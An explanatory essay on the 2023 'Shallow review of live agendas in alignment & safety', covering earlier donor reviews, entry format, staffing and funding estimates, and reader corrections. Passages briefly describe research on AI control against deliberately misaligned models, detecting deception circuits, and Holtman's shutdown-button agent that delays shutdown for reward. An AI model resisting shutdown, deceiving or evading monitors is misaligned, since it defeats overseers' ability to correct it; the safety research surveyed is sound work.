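# The 2023 "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety"

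## The donor reviews that came before it, 2016 to 2022

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* is an annotated index of the technical AI safety research under way in late 2023. Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, and a co-author who posts as Stag published it on 27 November 2023. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field discuss their work, and on the Alignment Forum, its more specialised sister site.

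Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Technical AI safety covers all technical work to stop capable AI systems causing large unintended harm, including alignment and work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. An agenda is a line of research with a stated aim and at least one person pursuing it, and it counts as live if someone was working on it recently. A theory of change is the steps by which a piece of research is expected to make AI safer. For example, someone who builds a lie detector for language models might reason that developers could use it to catch a deceptive system before they release it.

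From 2016 to 2021, Larks, a pseudonymous author with a background in institutional investment, wrote an annual review of what the field had produced in the past year.

### How the Larks reviews worked

Larks wrote for people deciding where to give money. In his sixth and last review, which covers December 2020 to November 2021, he compared his role to that of a securities analyst or of GiveWell, which assesses global health charities. He weighed each organisation's output for the year against its spending to get a sense of its cost-effectiveness. He also divided its cash and pledged funding by its budget for the coming year to calculate its runway, the time it could keep going without raising more. He used this as a rough measure of how urgently it needed donations.

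The 2021 review goes through 23 research organisations, then the funds and support groups around them. A typical section gives the founders and recent staff changes, a paragraph on each notable paper (usually with an opinion), and the finances.

The section on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley covers both its research and its finances. Larks thought Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* "an excellent paper". It offers a mathematical way to infer which variables come earlier in time without first assuming a causal diagram. He reported that MIRI had spent about $7.5 million in 2020 and a similar amount in 2021, planned to spend about $6 million in 2022, and held around $30 million. That was enough for roughly five years, and MIRI was not running a fundraiser, so even a donor who shared his admiration for the paper had little reason to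 give. MIRI also kept most of its research private, so Larks had few other papers to judge it by.

Runway varied enormously between organisations:

| Organisation | What it did | Planned 2022 spending | Cash and pledges | Runway, by Larks's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Academic research at UC Berkeley | $1.75 million | $11 million | 6.2 years |
| MIRI | Mathematical alignment research | $6 million | $30 million | 5.2 years |
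| Ought | An AI research assistant, built to make AI reasoning easier to check | $2 million | $3.8 million | 1.9 years |
| AI Safety Support | Coaching for people entering the field | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 years |
| AI Impacts | Background research, especially on AI timelines | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 years |

Larks was sceptical when charities said they needed more money because they wanted much more than 18 months of runway. By that standard, only the last two rows show a clear case for urgency. He called the calculation naïve and the figures "suggestive only", and he could not do it at all for some of the field. Oxford University had barred its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, and the institute could not share its accounts. The method was also of little use for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which had no obvious use for a small donor's money, though Larks thought a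 growing share of the best work was happening inside companies like these.

Larks concentrated on papers, partly because outreach is hard to measure and partly because of his theory of change. In this theory, researchers find interesting problems, which draws new people into the field. They solve some of them, which gives the field prestige and draws in more people. Eventually, enough AI researchers care about safety to adopt safer techniques voluntarily. Alex Flint's *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* called this thesis "completely wrong". Flint argued that growth makes deep work harder by default, because most people find it difficult to ignore the noise of a bigger field.

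Flint approved of Larks judging papers by reading them and forming a view instead of counting them. But he pointed out that the conclusion then depends entirely on what makes alignment research valuable, which is hard to settle even with years of hindsight. He asked which papers from 2012 had really moved the field forward. This is a serious problem for the comparison with securities analysis, because an analyst can divide a company's price by its earnings, while Larks had to weigh a budget against his own opinion of some papers.

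Larks also warned readers about his conflicts of interest. In earlier years he had held strict standards on them and had criticised people who did not. By 2021 he had so many, some of which he could not disclose, that he told readers to assume he might be conflicted about every organisation in the review. One reader objected that such a blanket warning was of little use and suggested marking the conflict with each organisation as mild or serious. Larks replied that he had drafted something like that, but that a separate ethical constraint made it difficult to reveal even that a particular conflict existed.

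Larks arranged the document by institution but also labelled papers with one of 21 informal tags, such as #Interpretability (working out what a trained model is computing internally) or #ValueLearning. Larks told readers to search for these tags, which served as a rough subject index.

At the end he disclosed his own donation in rot13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could reach their own view first. In 2021, after analysing 23 organisations, he chose the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects and individual researchers. He explained that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already well funded, and that others disclosed too little for him to evaluate. The fund's public disclosure had also been poor, but it had shown him enough privately. When he asked organisations which group other than their own they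 would most like to see funded, the fund won easily. He insisted that his choice was not a recommendation.

### Why Larks stopped

In August 2022 Larks announced that there would be no seventh review. He was busy, the reviews took a lot of time, and his conflicts of interest had multiplied. He had also written the reviews partly to make sure he stayed involved in the community, and that was no longer in doubt.

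Larks's remaining reason was that large donors now funded the field far better than when he had started, which undercut the purpose of the series. He named Open Philanthropy, a foundation that advises the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. If a small donor gives to a large organisation that these funders support, they can give less, so the donation in effect goes to whatever they fund next. If they have looked at a large organisation and turned it down, a small donor who disagrees is probably wrong. That leaves small groups the big funders have never heard of, and Larks doubted that he could help anyone find those. His argument depended on the big funders staying, and FTX collapsed in November 2022.

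Several readers thought Larks had drawn the wrong conclusion. One replied that the reviews could now matter by changing the minds of the large funders. Another thought the reviews' total benefit might be higher than ever because the field had more activity and more decisions to inform, but granted that Larks's time had also become more valuable. A third suggested a research assistant. Larks had advertised for one at the end of the 2021 review, where he complained that collecting scattered information left less time for analysis.

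Larks posted the same announcement on LessWrong, where one reader said they had never cared about the donation advice and used the reviews to catch up on research they had missed. They advised beginners to pick a dozen interesting-sounding papers from each year's edition. Another reader offered to take over the reviews and asked when the next one was due. Larks said mid-December, in time for the American charitable giving season.

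The reviews had plausibly become more valuable, but nobody in these exchanges, including Larks, had much evidence for it. Larks later wrote that the work had become somewhat painful and that he never really knew how many people it helped. The reviews earned plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors told him they had benefited, sometimes years afterwards and generally without saying by how much. The highlight he could recall was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but he knew of nothing specific that Suleyman had done as a result. A reader from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, offered to pay him for past reviews or to commission reports for 2022 and 2023. The offer shows that at least one person with access to money valued the work, but not that the work had influenced any donations.

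### The 2022 overview

Meanwhile, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) had written a different kind of guide, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, to explain the field to people who wanted to understand the research. They spent about 75 hours on it. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of the text, mostly while attending a summer research training programme.

The core is a table of 24 approaches. Thomas and Eli listed the problem each one tackles, a phrase on how, and its scale. The rows are a mix of companies, university labs and single ideas. OpenAI is listed with about 30 alignment researchers and 100 working on making AI more capable. A proposal to make models reason in readable English, so that an overseer can check their thoughts, is listed as roughly one person's summer project. Larks's format had no natural place for a project like this, because it has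 no financial accounts.

Explanations and opinions follow the table. Anthropic was trying to understand what individual parts of a neural network do, and Thomas doubted that this would scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Eli, who had once worked at Ought, estimated the chance of success for one part of its theory of change, which was to supervise the steps of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answers. His off-the-cuff estimate was a 10% chance that systems built this way could compete with ordinary training on the road to AGI. If so, he gave a 3% chance that they would be as capable and substantially better aligned, and then a 1% chance that Ought would build AGI or strongly influence whoever did. The product is 0.003%. He added that even so small a chance might justify the money, given the stakes, but he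 did not consider the approach among the most promising.

Larks had asked how long the same organisation's money would last, while Eli asked whether its plan could work. A donor would want both answers, but neither is robust. Thomas and Eli warned that many of their opinions could easily change, that they knew little about the academic work, and that the researchers they described had not endorsed the summaries. They invited corrections and welcomed future versions by other people.

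### An index instead of a ranking

Gavin Leech and Stag complained, as Thomas and Eli might have, that the existing maps of the field were mostly too old, and that there was no common knowledge of who was doing what, or of which ideas people had abandoned and which they had only renamed. They wanted readers to be able to look up what had happened to an idea they had heard about at a conference, or roughly how many people were working on it. They distinguished their aim from that of the "late Larks reviews", writing that they were "not primarily aiming to direct donations".

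Leech and Stag arranged the 2023 post by agenda, grouping related work whether it came from a large lab or one person. Larks had stuck to institutions because he trusted track records more than impressions of clever individuals, and because ordinary donors could hardly fund individual researchers. Those reasons matter much less when the reader isn't choosing a charity. Leech and Stag also dropped the runway calculation and the verdicts on papers. Many entries still include budgets, but as a rough indication of each effort's size.

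The change shows in Leech and Stag's entry for Elicit, the company that had grown out of Ought, which lists $9 million in resources but doesn't estimate runway or odds of success. The description of Elicit's aims is in quotation marks and matches, almost word for word, what Thomas and Eli had written about Ought the year before. Leech and Stag may have copied it from there, or all four may have drawn on Ought's own material. Either way, the 2023 review is closer in form to the 2022 overview than to the donor reviews.

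Leech and Stag kept some of Larks's habits. He had told readers to search his review instead of reading it from start to finish, and they designed theirs for the same use. They also disclosed conflicts of interest. Leech wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had written the document without funding and had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant for it. Larks had chosen that fund in 2021, and it was on the 2023 post's short list of suggested places to donate. The advice to let specialists distribute the money had also changed little.

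The 2023 post succeeded the Larks reviews for LessWrong readers who had used them to catch up on research, but not for donors comparing two charities, because it did not compare a year's output with a year's spending. It did not promise an annual series, and it ended with "See you in 5 years." But it opened by arguing that nobody can improve how a field allocates its resources without knowing the current allocation, a concern Larks would have shared. The same team and three new co-authors published *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) only 13 months later. They hoped it would let funders see quickly what already had money, but conceded that this was proving hard.

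## What the November 2023 post lists

Gavin Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He did not require a publication, a budget or a promising idea. He said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he doesn't go to parties.

Leech first planned to cover only alignment. Others pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including tests for dangerous abilities, so he widened the scope to technical AI safety. He still left out governance and advocacy, which he thought attracted attention without his help. This excluded some technical work that he admired, such as methods for monitoring who is using large amounts of computing power. He also left out secret work, and he did not look for research by academics who don't call their work alignment.

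That last exclusion matters most to anyone using the post as a census. If two people work on the same mathematics of robust learning, the post is likely to list only the one who talks to the alignment community. Leech thought the amount of missing academic work was "notable" but did not estimate it.

### How to read an entry

Every full entry has the same fields. This is the one for Timaeus, a research group that launched in October 2023:

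| Field | Timaeus |
|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | Build tools to detect, locate and interpret phase transitions in training |
| Theory of change | Catch dangerous capabilities and values as they form, instead of after training |
| Some names | Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel |
| Estimated FTEs | 10 |
| Some outputs in 2023 | Work on dynamical phase transitions and on degeneracy in singular models |
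| Critiques | Links labelled "self", "Ege" and "Skalse" |
| Funder | Manifund |
| Five criteria for judging an organisation (explained below) | ? |
| Resources | $145,000 |

A phase transition here is a fairly abrupt change in a model's internal structure during training. Timaeus hoped that these changes would leave traces showing where the model had built a new ability and how that ability worked. The group drew on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In its Manifund funding proposal, the team planned to start with models whose internal structures were already known. They would look for transitions during training, examine the model at each one, and compare what they found with the structures in the finished model. A mismatch would probably count against the idea.

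Leech told one commenter that the names are there to help readers find their way around, not as an honour. FTE stands for full-time equivalent, so two people working half-time count as one. Ten FTEs are hard to reconcile with a grant of $145,000, which comes to $14,500 each. The proposal named a core team of four, and Timaeus announced at its launch that it had just hired several research assistants, so the ten probably include people the grant could not have supported for long.

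A small figure under "Resources" was a poor guide to what a group might become. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes the Timaeus funding as $143,000 for a planned six-month project and adds that Timaeus received another $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that autumn. The second grant would have roughly quadrupled the figure in the entry. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which won a $160 million grant. That document is a fundraising appeal and presents Timaeus as Manifund's best early bet.

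The line with the question mark comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, proposed a set of tests for an organisation trying to build AGI. Leech took five of them:

- **Trustworthy command:** whether the people in charge can be trusted with the decisions they would face.
- **Closure:** whether the project can keep dangerous research to itself.
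- **Opsec:** whether it can protect that research from spies and thieves.
- **Common good:** whether it is committed to benefiting everyone.
- **Alignment mindset:** whether its staff keep looking for ways their own safety plan could fail.

The sixth test is whether the project has enough resources, which have their own line in the review.

Every entry that includes the five criteria answers them with a single question mark. Leech called this "Chekhov's evaluation", after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must eventually go off. He wanted to remind readers how little people in the field often know about each other, not to insult anyone. The criteria also fit many entries badly. For example, asking whether Anthropic can protect its research from theft makes much more sense than asking who commands a mathematician working alone.

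### The five groups

Leech and Stag sorted the agendas into four groups by approach and added a fifth for organisations that pursue several at once. They warned that the categories overlap a lot and that readers were unlikely to like them.

**Understand existing models.** Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous. Companies often release models with abilities that nobody has discovered yet, and developers need to know about these abilities to decide what security to use.

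Interpretability researchers look inside the model. Those in the "ambitious" camp want to reconstruct its algorithms from the bottom up by finding the circuits of connected parts that carry out each step. If they found a circuit for deceiving people, developers could edit or delete the model. If reconstructing the algorithms proves too hard, the fallback is concept-based interpretability, in which researchers would try to identify something higher-level, such as the model's objectives, without understanding all the underlying circuits.

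**Control the thing.** The largest entry by far is prosaic alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, for example by training it on human feedback. Leech wrote that it is "not really an agenda" but a part of other agendas. He had to supply the theory of change himself, and the best version he could construct was that developers can see some of the ways a model over-optimises for the wrong thing and correct them. He thought this relied on several assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt.

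Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight would train models to reason in readable English and penalise them for dangerous thoughts. This only helps if the written reasoning produces the answer, and the 2023 outputs in the entry are studies of whether it does. Activation engineers change the numbers inside a running model to steer its behaviour. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, works on ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

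**Make AI solve it.** OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to be ready to align an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The system would then help with the harder problems. Cyborgism has a similar purpose, but researchers use language models to extend their own thinking instead of handing the work to autonomous agents. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University jointly studied how to train models to be truthful about questions their human judges can't answer. One method is debate, in which models argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

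**Theory.** The Open Agency Architecture is one of the most ambitious plans in the review. AI would help build a detailed simulation of the world that people can understand. People would state their preferences about the future, and a formal proof would show that the AI's plan respects them, at least roughly. This approach would require people to describe physical situations with more mathematical precision than anyone has managed before.

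John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions tests the more basic hypothesis that many kinds of mind learn similar concepts because the world lends itself to them. If so, researchers could worry less about whether an AGI would know what people mean by love.

Performative prediction is about forecasts that change the thing they predict. A trusted forecast of a bank run, for instance, could cause one. An AI system that optimized only for accuracy might therefore manipulate the world to make its forecasts come true. Rubi Hudson was studying whether scoring several predictors jointly could remove that incentive.

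The **labs with miscellaneous efforts** group covers DeepMind's alignment team, Anthropic, Apollo, FAR, David Krueger's academic lab and the AI Objectives Institute. DeepMind's team worked on theory, threat models and small-scale methods. FAR looks for ways to attack AI systems, including those meant to supervise other systems, and takes on projects that are too large for most academics but could embarrass the companies.

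### How far the numbers go

Leech and Stag suggested that the staffing and funding figures "might be a reasonable proxy" for the size of an effort. The edited LessWrong version has 55 entries, not counting the appendices. The table totals the staffing estimates, excluding prosaic alignment and EleutherAI's roughly 50 part-time volunteers.

| Group | Entries | Stated FTEs | Entries with no FTE figure |
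|---|---|---|---|
| Understand existing models | 11 | 189 | 4 |
| Control the thing | 14 | 59.5 | 6 |
| Make AI solve it | 6 | 38 | 3 |
| Theory | 18 | 67–71 | 2 |
| Labs with miscellaneous efforts | 6 | 143 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | about 500 | 15 |

Prosaic alignment alone adds about 1,000, or "~~1,000" as Leech wrote it, with a second tilde for extra doubt.

Theory has a third of the entries but only about 14% of the staff outside prosaic alignment. Half of its entries list three people or fewer, and nearly half of its staff are in three entries: the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent future AI systems from deliberately causing vast suffering; Conjecture, a company that wanted to build AI around human-like reasoning; and FOCAL, an academic lab that studies game theory for AI. A reader who scrolled through the post could easily think theorists made up much more of the field than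 they did. This finding is fairly safe, because even if there were twice as many theorists as estimated, theory's share of staff would still be well below its share of entries.

The total of 500 is much less reliable. Nearly half of it comes from figures that Leech and Stag marked with a question mark, including 80 for ambitious interpretability and 60 for Anthropic, two of the three largest contributions. Even careful figures depend on what counts as full-time. A reader of Leech's Effective Altruism Forum post who worked on causal foundations, which uses causal models to study AI agents, supplied that agenda's estimate of 4 to 8 but wasn't sure how to count PhD students who spent only part of their time on it.

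Some people also appear twice. The 80 interpretability researchers explicitly include staff at Anthropic, Apollo and DeepMind, which have their own entries of 60, 14 and about 40 people. Chris Olah is named under both interpretability and Anthropic, and Neel Nanda under both interpretability and DeepMind. Activation engineering has two entries, with about 15 and 20 people, which share two named researchers and the same list of outputs.

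Missing figures, on the other hand, lower the total. The post gives no staffing figure for red-teaming, where researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, or for DeepMind's scalable oversight team. The theory total omits ARC Theory, the group around Paul Christiano. It is hard to tell whether 500 is too high or too low, so it supports little more than "hundreds, not thousands".

The money is worse. Only 25 entries give an amount, and the amounts measure different things:

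- Redwood's $5.3 million is its whole budget for the previous year, and it appears in two entries, so anyone adding up the column would count it twice.
- The $10.6 million under "indirect deception monitoring" is for the whole of the Center for AI Safety, which does much else besides.
- The Open Agency Architecture has "very roughly" £50 million and an estimated five people. This can hardly be what five people spend in a year.
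- The Center for Human-Compatible AI has $12.2 million, dated 2021. That is far closer to the reserves Larks had reported for it than to its planned spending, so it is probably not an annual budget.

Superalignment has the largest listed budget, about $100 million of computing power, which is a fifth of what OpenAI had secured. Anthropic's entry gives a similar total. Hudson's work on performative prediction has the smallest, with one person and $33,200. Superalignment's figure is about 3,000 times larger, but it covers computing and not salaries, while Hudson's is a small grant. Better accounting wouldn't close that gap, but when two agendas are of similar size, readers can't tell from these figures which had more money to spend.

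### Critiques without summaries

The critiques field is among the most useful parts of the post but also among the least finished. Of the 55 entries, 34 point to some criticism. Leech and Stag usually give only the critic's surname as a link, so a reader has to open it to find out how serious the objection is and whether anyone has answered it. The field for imitation learning contains only the word "many".

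The post links to seven critiques of ambitious interpretability and a summary of their arguments. It also gives seven links for superalignment, one of them labelled "Gao lol". The critiques field is empty or contains a question mark for performative prediction, a two-person attempt to define disempowerment mathematically, and several other small projects.

An empty critique field doesn't mean a project is free of problems, because critics are more likely to write about something famous, and a project with one researcher may never have had a hostile reader. Size doesn't fully explain the gaps, though. The field is also blank for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has 15 people, and for DeepMind's scalable oversight team, while 12 of the 18 theory entries have a critique even though most are tiny. This may be partly because a few people wrote about other people's plans. Soares, presumably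 Nate Soares of MIRI, appears as a critic in five entries across the review.

FOCAL submitted the criticism that its own theory of change was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". This is more informative than most of the links because readers can see the objection without leaving the page.

### What Leech thought of the field

In a short editorial before the list, Leech wrote with low confidence that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal circuits, "probably has its share of people by now". He granted that it was an excellent way into the field, with plenty of projects ready for beginners. A footnote to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* quotes almost the opposite view from the writer Niplav, who thought interpretability could absorb nearly unlimited effort with only slowly diminishing returns. The staffing figures show that interpretability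 was popular, but not whether the next researcher would do more good there or elsewhere.

He also thought the big labs were "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided. He thought this would work only if AI abilities didn't increase suddenly and models didn't learn wrong lessons that nobody could undo. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all have entries under this heading, but only OpenAI's lists any staff or funding. The list therefore offers some support for his judgement about OpenAI and very little for the other two.

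He was most pessimistic about the field's overall plan. He thought nobody was coordinating it, so in practice researchers would "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". His examples included training on human feedback, limiting what models can do, isolating them, choosing their training data carefully and getting AI to do some of the alignment research. Several imperfect defences can be much better than one if they fail for different reasons, but they could all fail together once systems become more capable than the ones researchers tested them on.

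### The graveyard

Leech and Stag also listed 17 agendas that seemed to be dead. They first published this "graveyard" in a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, to shorten the main one, and later merged it back in.

For more than half of the 17, the post names a successor that is still active. It says that work on impact measures, which tried to stop AI systems from causing large side effects, had become "power aversion". Oracle AI, the old proposal to build a system that only answers questions, had been absorbed into language models rather than dying out, according to the post. It lists no successor for others, such as logical inductors, a mathematical account of how to reason under uncertainty about logic.

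The graveyard suggests that many specific ideas had survived under new names or inside larger projects. This complicates Leech's claim that, except for very broad topics, the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. The graveyard also includes debate, with a note that it had been renamed, although one live entry describes its work as "debate 2.0" and another lists a new debate method among its outputs.

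The graveyard gives almost no reasons why people dropped an idea. A newcomer who wanted to revive quantilizers, a proposal for AI systems that avoid pushing any goal to extremes, could learn that the idea seemed abandoned but not why.

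## How readers used, corrected and criticised it

A LessWrong moderator curated the post, which means selecting it for wider promotion, and wrote that posts like it "should come out every few months". By May 2025 it had 348 points and 73 comments, more than any other post on the profile of the user technicalities. The Effective Altruism Forum version received 76 points and eight comments.

LessWrong users also vote each year on which older posts have held up. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, they nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted. The shallow review came 46th, which put it among the 50 posts that the site displays as the best of the year. The organisers gave more weight to the votes of established users, up to 14 times as much for a few of them, so the ranking reflects the views of long-standing members more than those of the newcomers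 who might need an overview most.

The profile shows only one written review of the post. In what appears to be that review, on the post's LessWrong page, the reviewer calls it "the post I come back to" for a reminder of which agendas different organisations are pursuing. Leech and Stag had a very similar use in mind.

### Who used it

One commenter, who had been away from alignment for six months and wanted to set up a new research agenda, found *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* especially useful for that. Someone from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, called the list "great for our Summer 2024 Program planning". Neither said which entries had helped or what they did differently. The MATS commenter was also replying to praise from Leech, who had written that the programme works well on average and had suggested donating to it.

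Links from other posts are weaker evidence of use. AE Studio, a software company that had taken up alignment research, linked to the review from its "Neglected Approaches" agenda in December 2023, its survey of alignment researchers in February 2024 and its write-up of the results that May. The review was an obvious place for a company looking for neglected ideas to check what others were already doing, but the links don't show that AE Studio chose a project or a survey question because of it. Someone also linked to the review in an April 2024 discussion of how many AI safety researchers there are. Anyone who used the review's staffing estimates as a headcount would have counted some people more than once.

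The most technical discussion in the comments began with the remark "See also Holtman's neglected result". The result concerns corrigibility, the problem of getting a powerful AI system to keep accepting correction from people. Holtman's paper models an agent with a shutdown button. In one example, the agent earns 10 points for a step of ordinary work, or 8 if it uses the step to delay the button press, and it can earn nothing after the press. The agent's best policy is to delay 12 times, so that the press comes after 14 steps instead of six. Holtman proposes compensating the agent at the moment of the press for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, so that it gains nothing by delaying.

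A pointer to Holtman's neglected paper led one commenter to spend an hour or two on it and conclude that it did not solve corrigibility. The commenter argued that a later change to the rewards upset the balance and gave the agent a reason to press the shutdown button itself. Holtman replied that the change was meant to make the agent protect the equipment it would need to carry out its shutdown instructions. He added that if the agent had any incentive to press the button, his simulation would have revealed it and his proof would have been impossible. They did not settle the matter.

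### Corrections, mostly from the people concerned

Leech and Stag predicted that the post "probably still contains >10 inaccurate claims". Commenters found about half a dozen clear errors, along with many omissions. These are five of the errors:

| Subject | What the post first said | Correction | Edited LessWrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3–6 FTEs | About two full-time employees and another major contributor | 2 FTEs |
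| Reverse-engineering models by hand | "Unclear if this is being pushed much anymore" | Three of four outputs from one mentor's MATS group did this | "Alive and well", with three examples |
| Research on "catastrophic Goodhart", or how optimising an imperfect measure can go badly wrong | Funded by MIRI | The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it retroactively | Under another entry, which names that fund |
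| Victor Levoso's interpretability project | Funded by Lightspeed Grants | He had received no grant | No entry |
| An Anthropic researcher | Zac Hatfield-Dobbs | Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Correct name |

The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to describe realistic agents mathematically and work out what it would mean for one to be aligned with people. One reader pointed out that Leech and Stag had overestimated its full-time staff by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and supplied two missing funders. Another was delighted that people were "writing good summaries" of the agenda, so the review's entry seems to have explained the idea well.

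Gavin Leech's Effective Altruism Forum version of the review lists Levoso as having $86,000 from Lightspeed to study whether models trained with a Google method learn from rewards while in use. Levoso wrote on LessWrong that Lightspeed had turned him down and that he had no funding. He quoted the post's figure as $68,000, so somebody may have swapped the digits.

Stag had found the grant in a published list of recommendations. Another commenter had heard that Lightspeed was using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, and that the fund had published the list before Lightspeed was ready. Levoso later reported that he would get a grant after all, because Jaan Tallinn had increased his donations through Lightspeed. The money had not arrived, and Lightspeed warned that the amount might change. The entry was wrong when Leech and Stag published it but may have become roughly right within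 weeks. The "Funded by" field could not distinguish recommended grants from paid ones.

Someone who worked on causal foundations listed four outputs from 2023 that seemed to them as important as the paper on deception already in the entry:

- an overview of the whole agenda;
- a common framework for competing decision theories;
- a method for discovering which parts of a system are agents;
- a paper arguing that corrigibility is not quite the right goal for safe shutdown.

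Leech promised to edit the entry, and the LessWrong version now includes the first three. The fourth seems to be a paper he had already cited elsewhere in the review as a critique of work on corrigibility.

Leech and Stag also wrongly cited a comment by Soares as a criticism of the Open Agency Architecture. A reader pointed out that Soares was only summarising the plan, and had said so. The review names Soares as a critic in five entries, and at least one of them therefore doesn't point to a criticism. Another writer objected more mildly that his post, which the review cites as a possible critique of mild optimisation, was mostly about something broader.

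Most of the factual corrections came from people fixing entries about their own work. Nobody checked all 55 entries, so those whose researchers didn't comment may contain unreported errors. The prediction of more than ten false claims therefore looks reasonable and perhaps optimistic.

The most important omission was an agenda for using untrusted models safely. A commenter described surrounding such a model with filters, other models and human reviewers, so that an attempt to take over would be more likely to fail and to be caught. Leech added an entry called "Safety scaffolds" and credited Zach Stein-Perlman. The post already covered Redwood's control evaluations, which test whether a set of precautions would catch a deliberately misaligned model. A Redwood employee said the tests and the precautions belonged to one methodology. Another commenter thought they had two uses, finding out whether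 a model is safe and making its deployment safer. The edited post keeps two entries but notes that Redwood conceived them as one initiative.

Redwood's researchers published *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* before the end of the year, and it came first in LessWrong's vote on 2023 posts. Without that comment, the review would have been missing half of the agenda the paper belongs to.

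### Two terms with other meanings

One reader was surprised not to find iterated amplification, a proposal to start with a weak but aligned AI system and use it repeatedly to help train stronger ones. The reply was that it was in the graveyard under the abbreviation IDA, and that people now tended to talk about scalable oversight and recursive reward modelling instead. The edited post spells out the name, with an arrow to "Critiques and recursive reward modelling".

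The reader was not satisfied. As they understood it, recursive reward modelling keeps a person judging the model's work with help from AI, while iterated amplification can in principle continue without a person. They saw scalable oversight as the problem of giving a very capable model a good training signal, which both methods are meant to solve. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and a 2022 Anthropic paper, which use the term this way. On that reading, scalable oversight belongs under "Control the thing" instead of "Make AI solve it" and is quite different from inspecting a model's internals. Leech and Stag had called it "hard to cleanly distinguish" from ambitious interpretability.

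The same reader objected to the term "prosaic alignment", which Leech used for work on a model's outputs. Leech preferred "blind output alignment" but kept "prosaic alignment" because it was "well-established". The reader said Paul Christiano had coined the term for aligning prosaic AI, meaning systems built with roughly the methods people already use. By that definition, it would cover any technique for aligning a deep neural network, including much of what the review lists elsewhere. No one replied to this point in the comments, but the 2024 edition changed the label.

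This matters because the post was meant to separate abandoned ideas from renamed ones. If the reader was right, the arrow from iterated amplification connects two different proposals for the same problem, and a newcomer could easily mistake them for a single renamed idea.

Another commenter doubted that the entries on imitation learning and reward learning captured what supporters of these approaches hoped for. In some of this work, the AI remains uncertain about what people want and can ask them.

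### Work outside LessWrong

The sharpest criticism of the post's scope came from a commenter who thought it reinforced a bubble. They argued that research on cooperation and game theory was mature and that many academics in different countries worked on it, but that the post had picked a few projects familiar to LessWrong readers. Their best counterexample was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation programme that had funded 16 university projects with grants of $250,000 to $800,000 each, or at least $4 million in total.

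Leech added a line about another suggestion, "ecosystems of intelligence". He looked quickly at the programme's 16 projects and thought only Sharon Li's work was relevant to AGI, but invited the commenter to correct him. The commenter had read the abstracts and thought most of the projects were potentially relevant. They added that Open Philanthropy was a partner in the programme and its staff helped evaluate proposals, so it was unlikely to have backed many irrelevant ones.

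Neither Leech nor the commenter had examined the 16 projects in depth, and they disagreed partly about what counts as AGI safety. The commenter rejected a sharp divide between AGI safety and the safety of present systems. Leech's stated selection rule required only that he had heard of a project and knew that people were working on it. All 16 met that rule by the end of the exchange, so he was clearly also applying a test of relevance to AGI. That test is reasonable in a review of AGI safety, but readers can't see where he set the threshold. Leech said he would consider a second review if someone funded it.

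Another reader went further and suggested that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter is happening under other labels, such as control theory or differential geometry. Someone asked for details, hoping for recommendations, but was only referred to the post's remark about ordinary academics. Without examples, the claim is hard to assess.

### One list or a grid

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked where in the review the design of AI systems belonged, including whether to build a system from separate modules, what kind of model to use for each one, and how the system should make decisions. Gavin replied that this was not a separate approach, because most agendas had their own answers to these questions. He added that almost everyone except Conjecture and the Open Agency Architecture was working with neural networks.

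The reader answered that this took an architecture as given instead of designing one. Their example was an agent that uses a Bayesian network (a graph of probabilistic relationships) as its model of the world and a separate planning algorithm to pursue limited aspirations. Leech suggested that it could go under end-to-end solutions, getting a model to learn what people want, or breaking tasks into parts. All three are defensible, but someone searching for new architectures would have to know to check each one.

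A LessWrong commenter proposed sorting safety work along two dimensions instead. One is the level of the system, and has five values: a single AI, a human working with an AI, a group of AIs, a whole society of humans and AIs, and an AI lab. The other is the stage at which the work applies:

| Stage | Some of the commenter's examples |
|---|---|
| Design | Basic research, mathematics, the science of agency |
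| Training | Human feedback, interpretability, evaluations |
| Deployment | Monitoring, preventing misuse, protecting model weights |
| Long-term evolution | Economic incentives, effects on society, governance |

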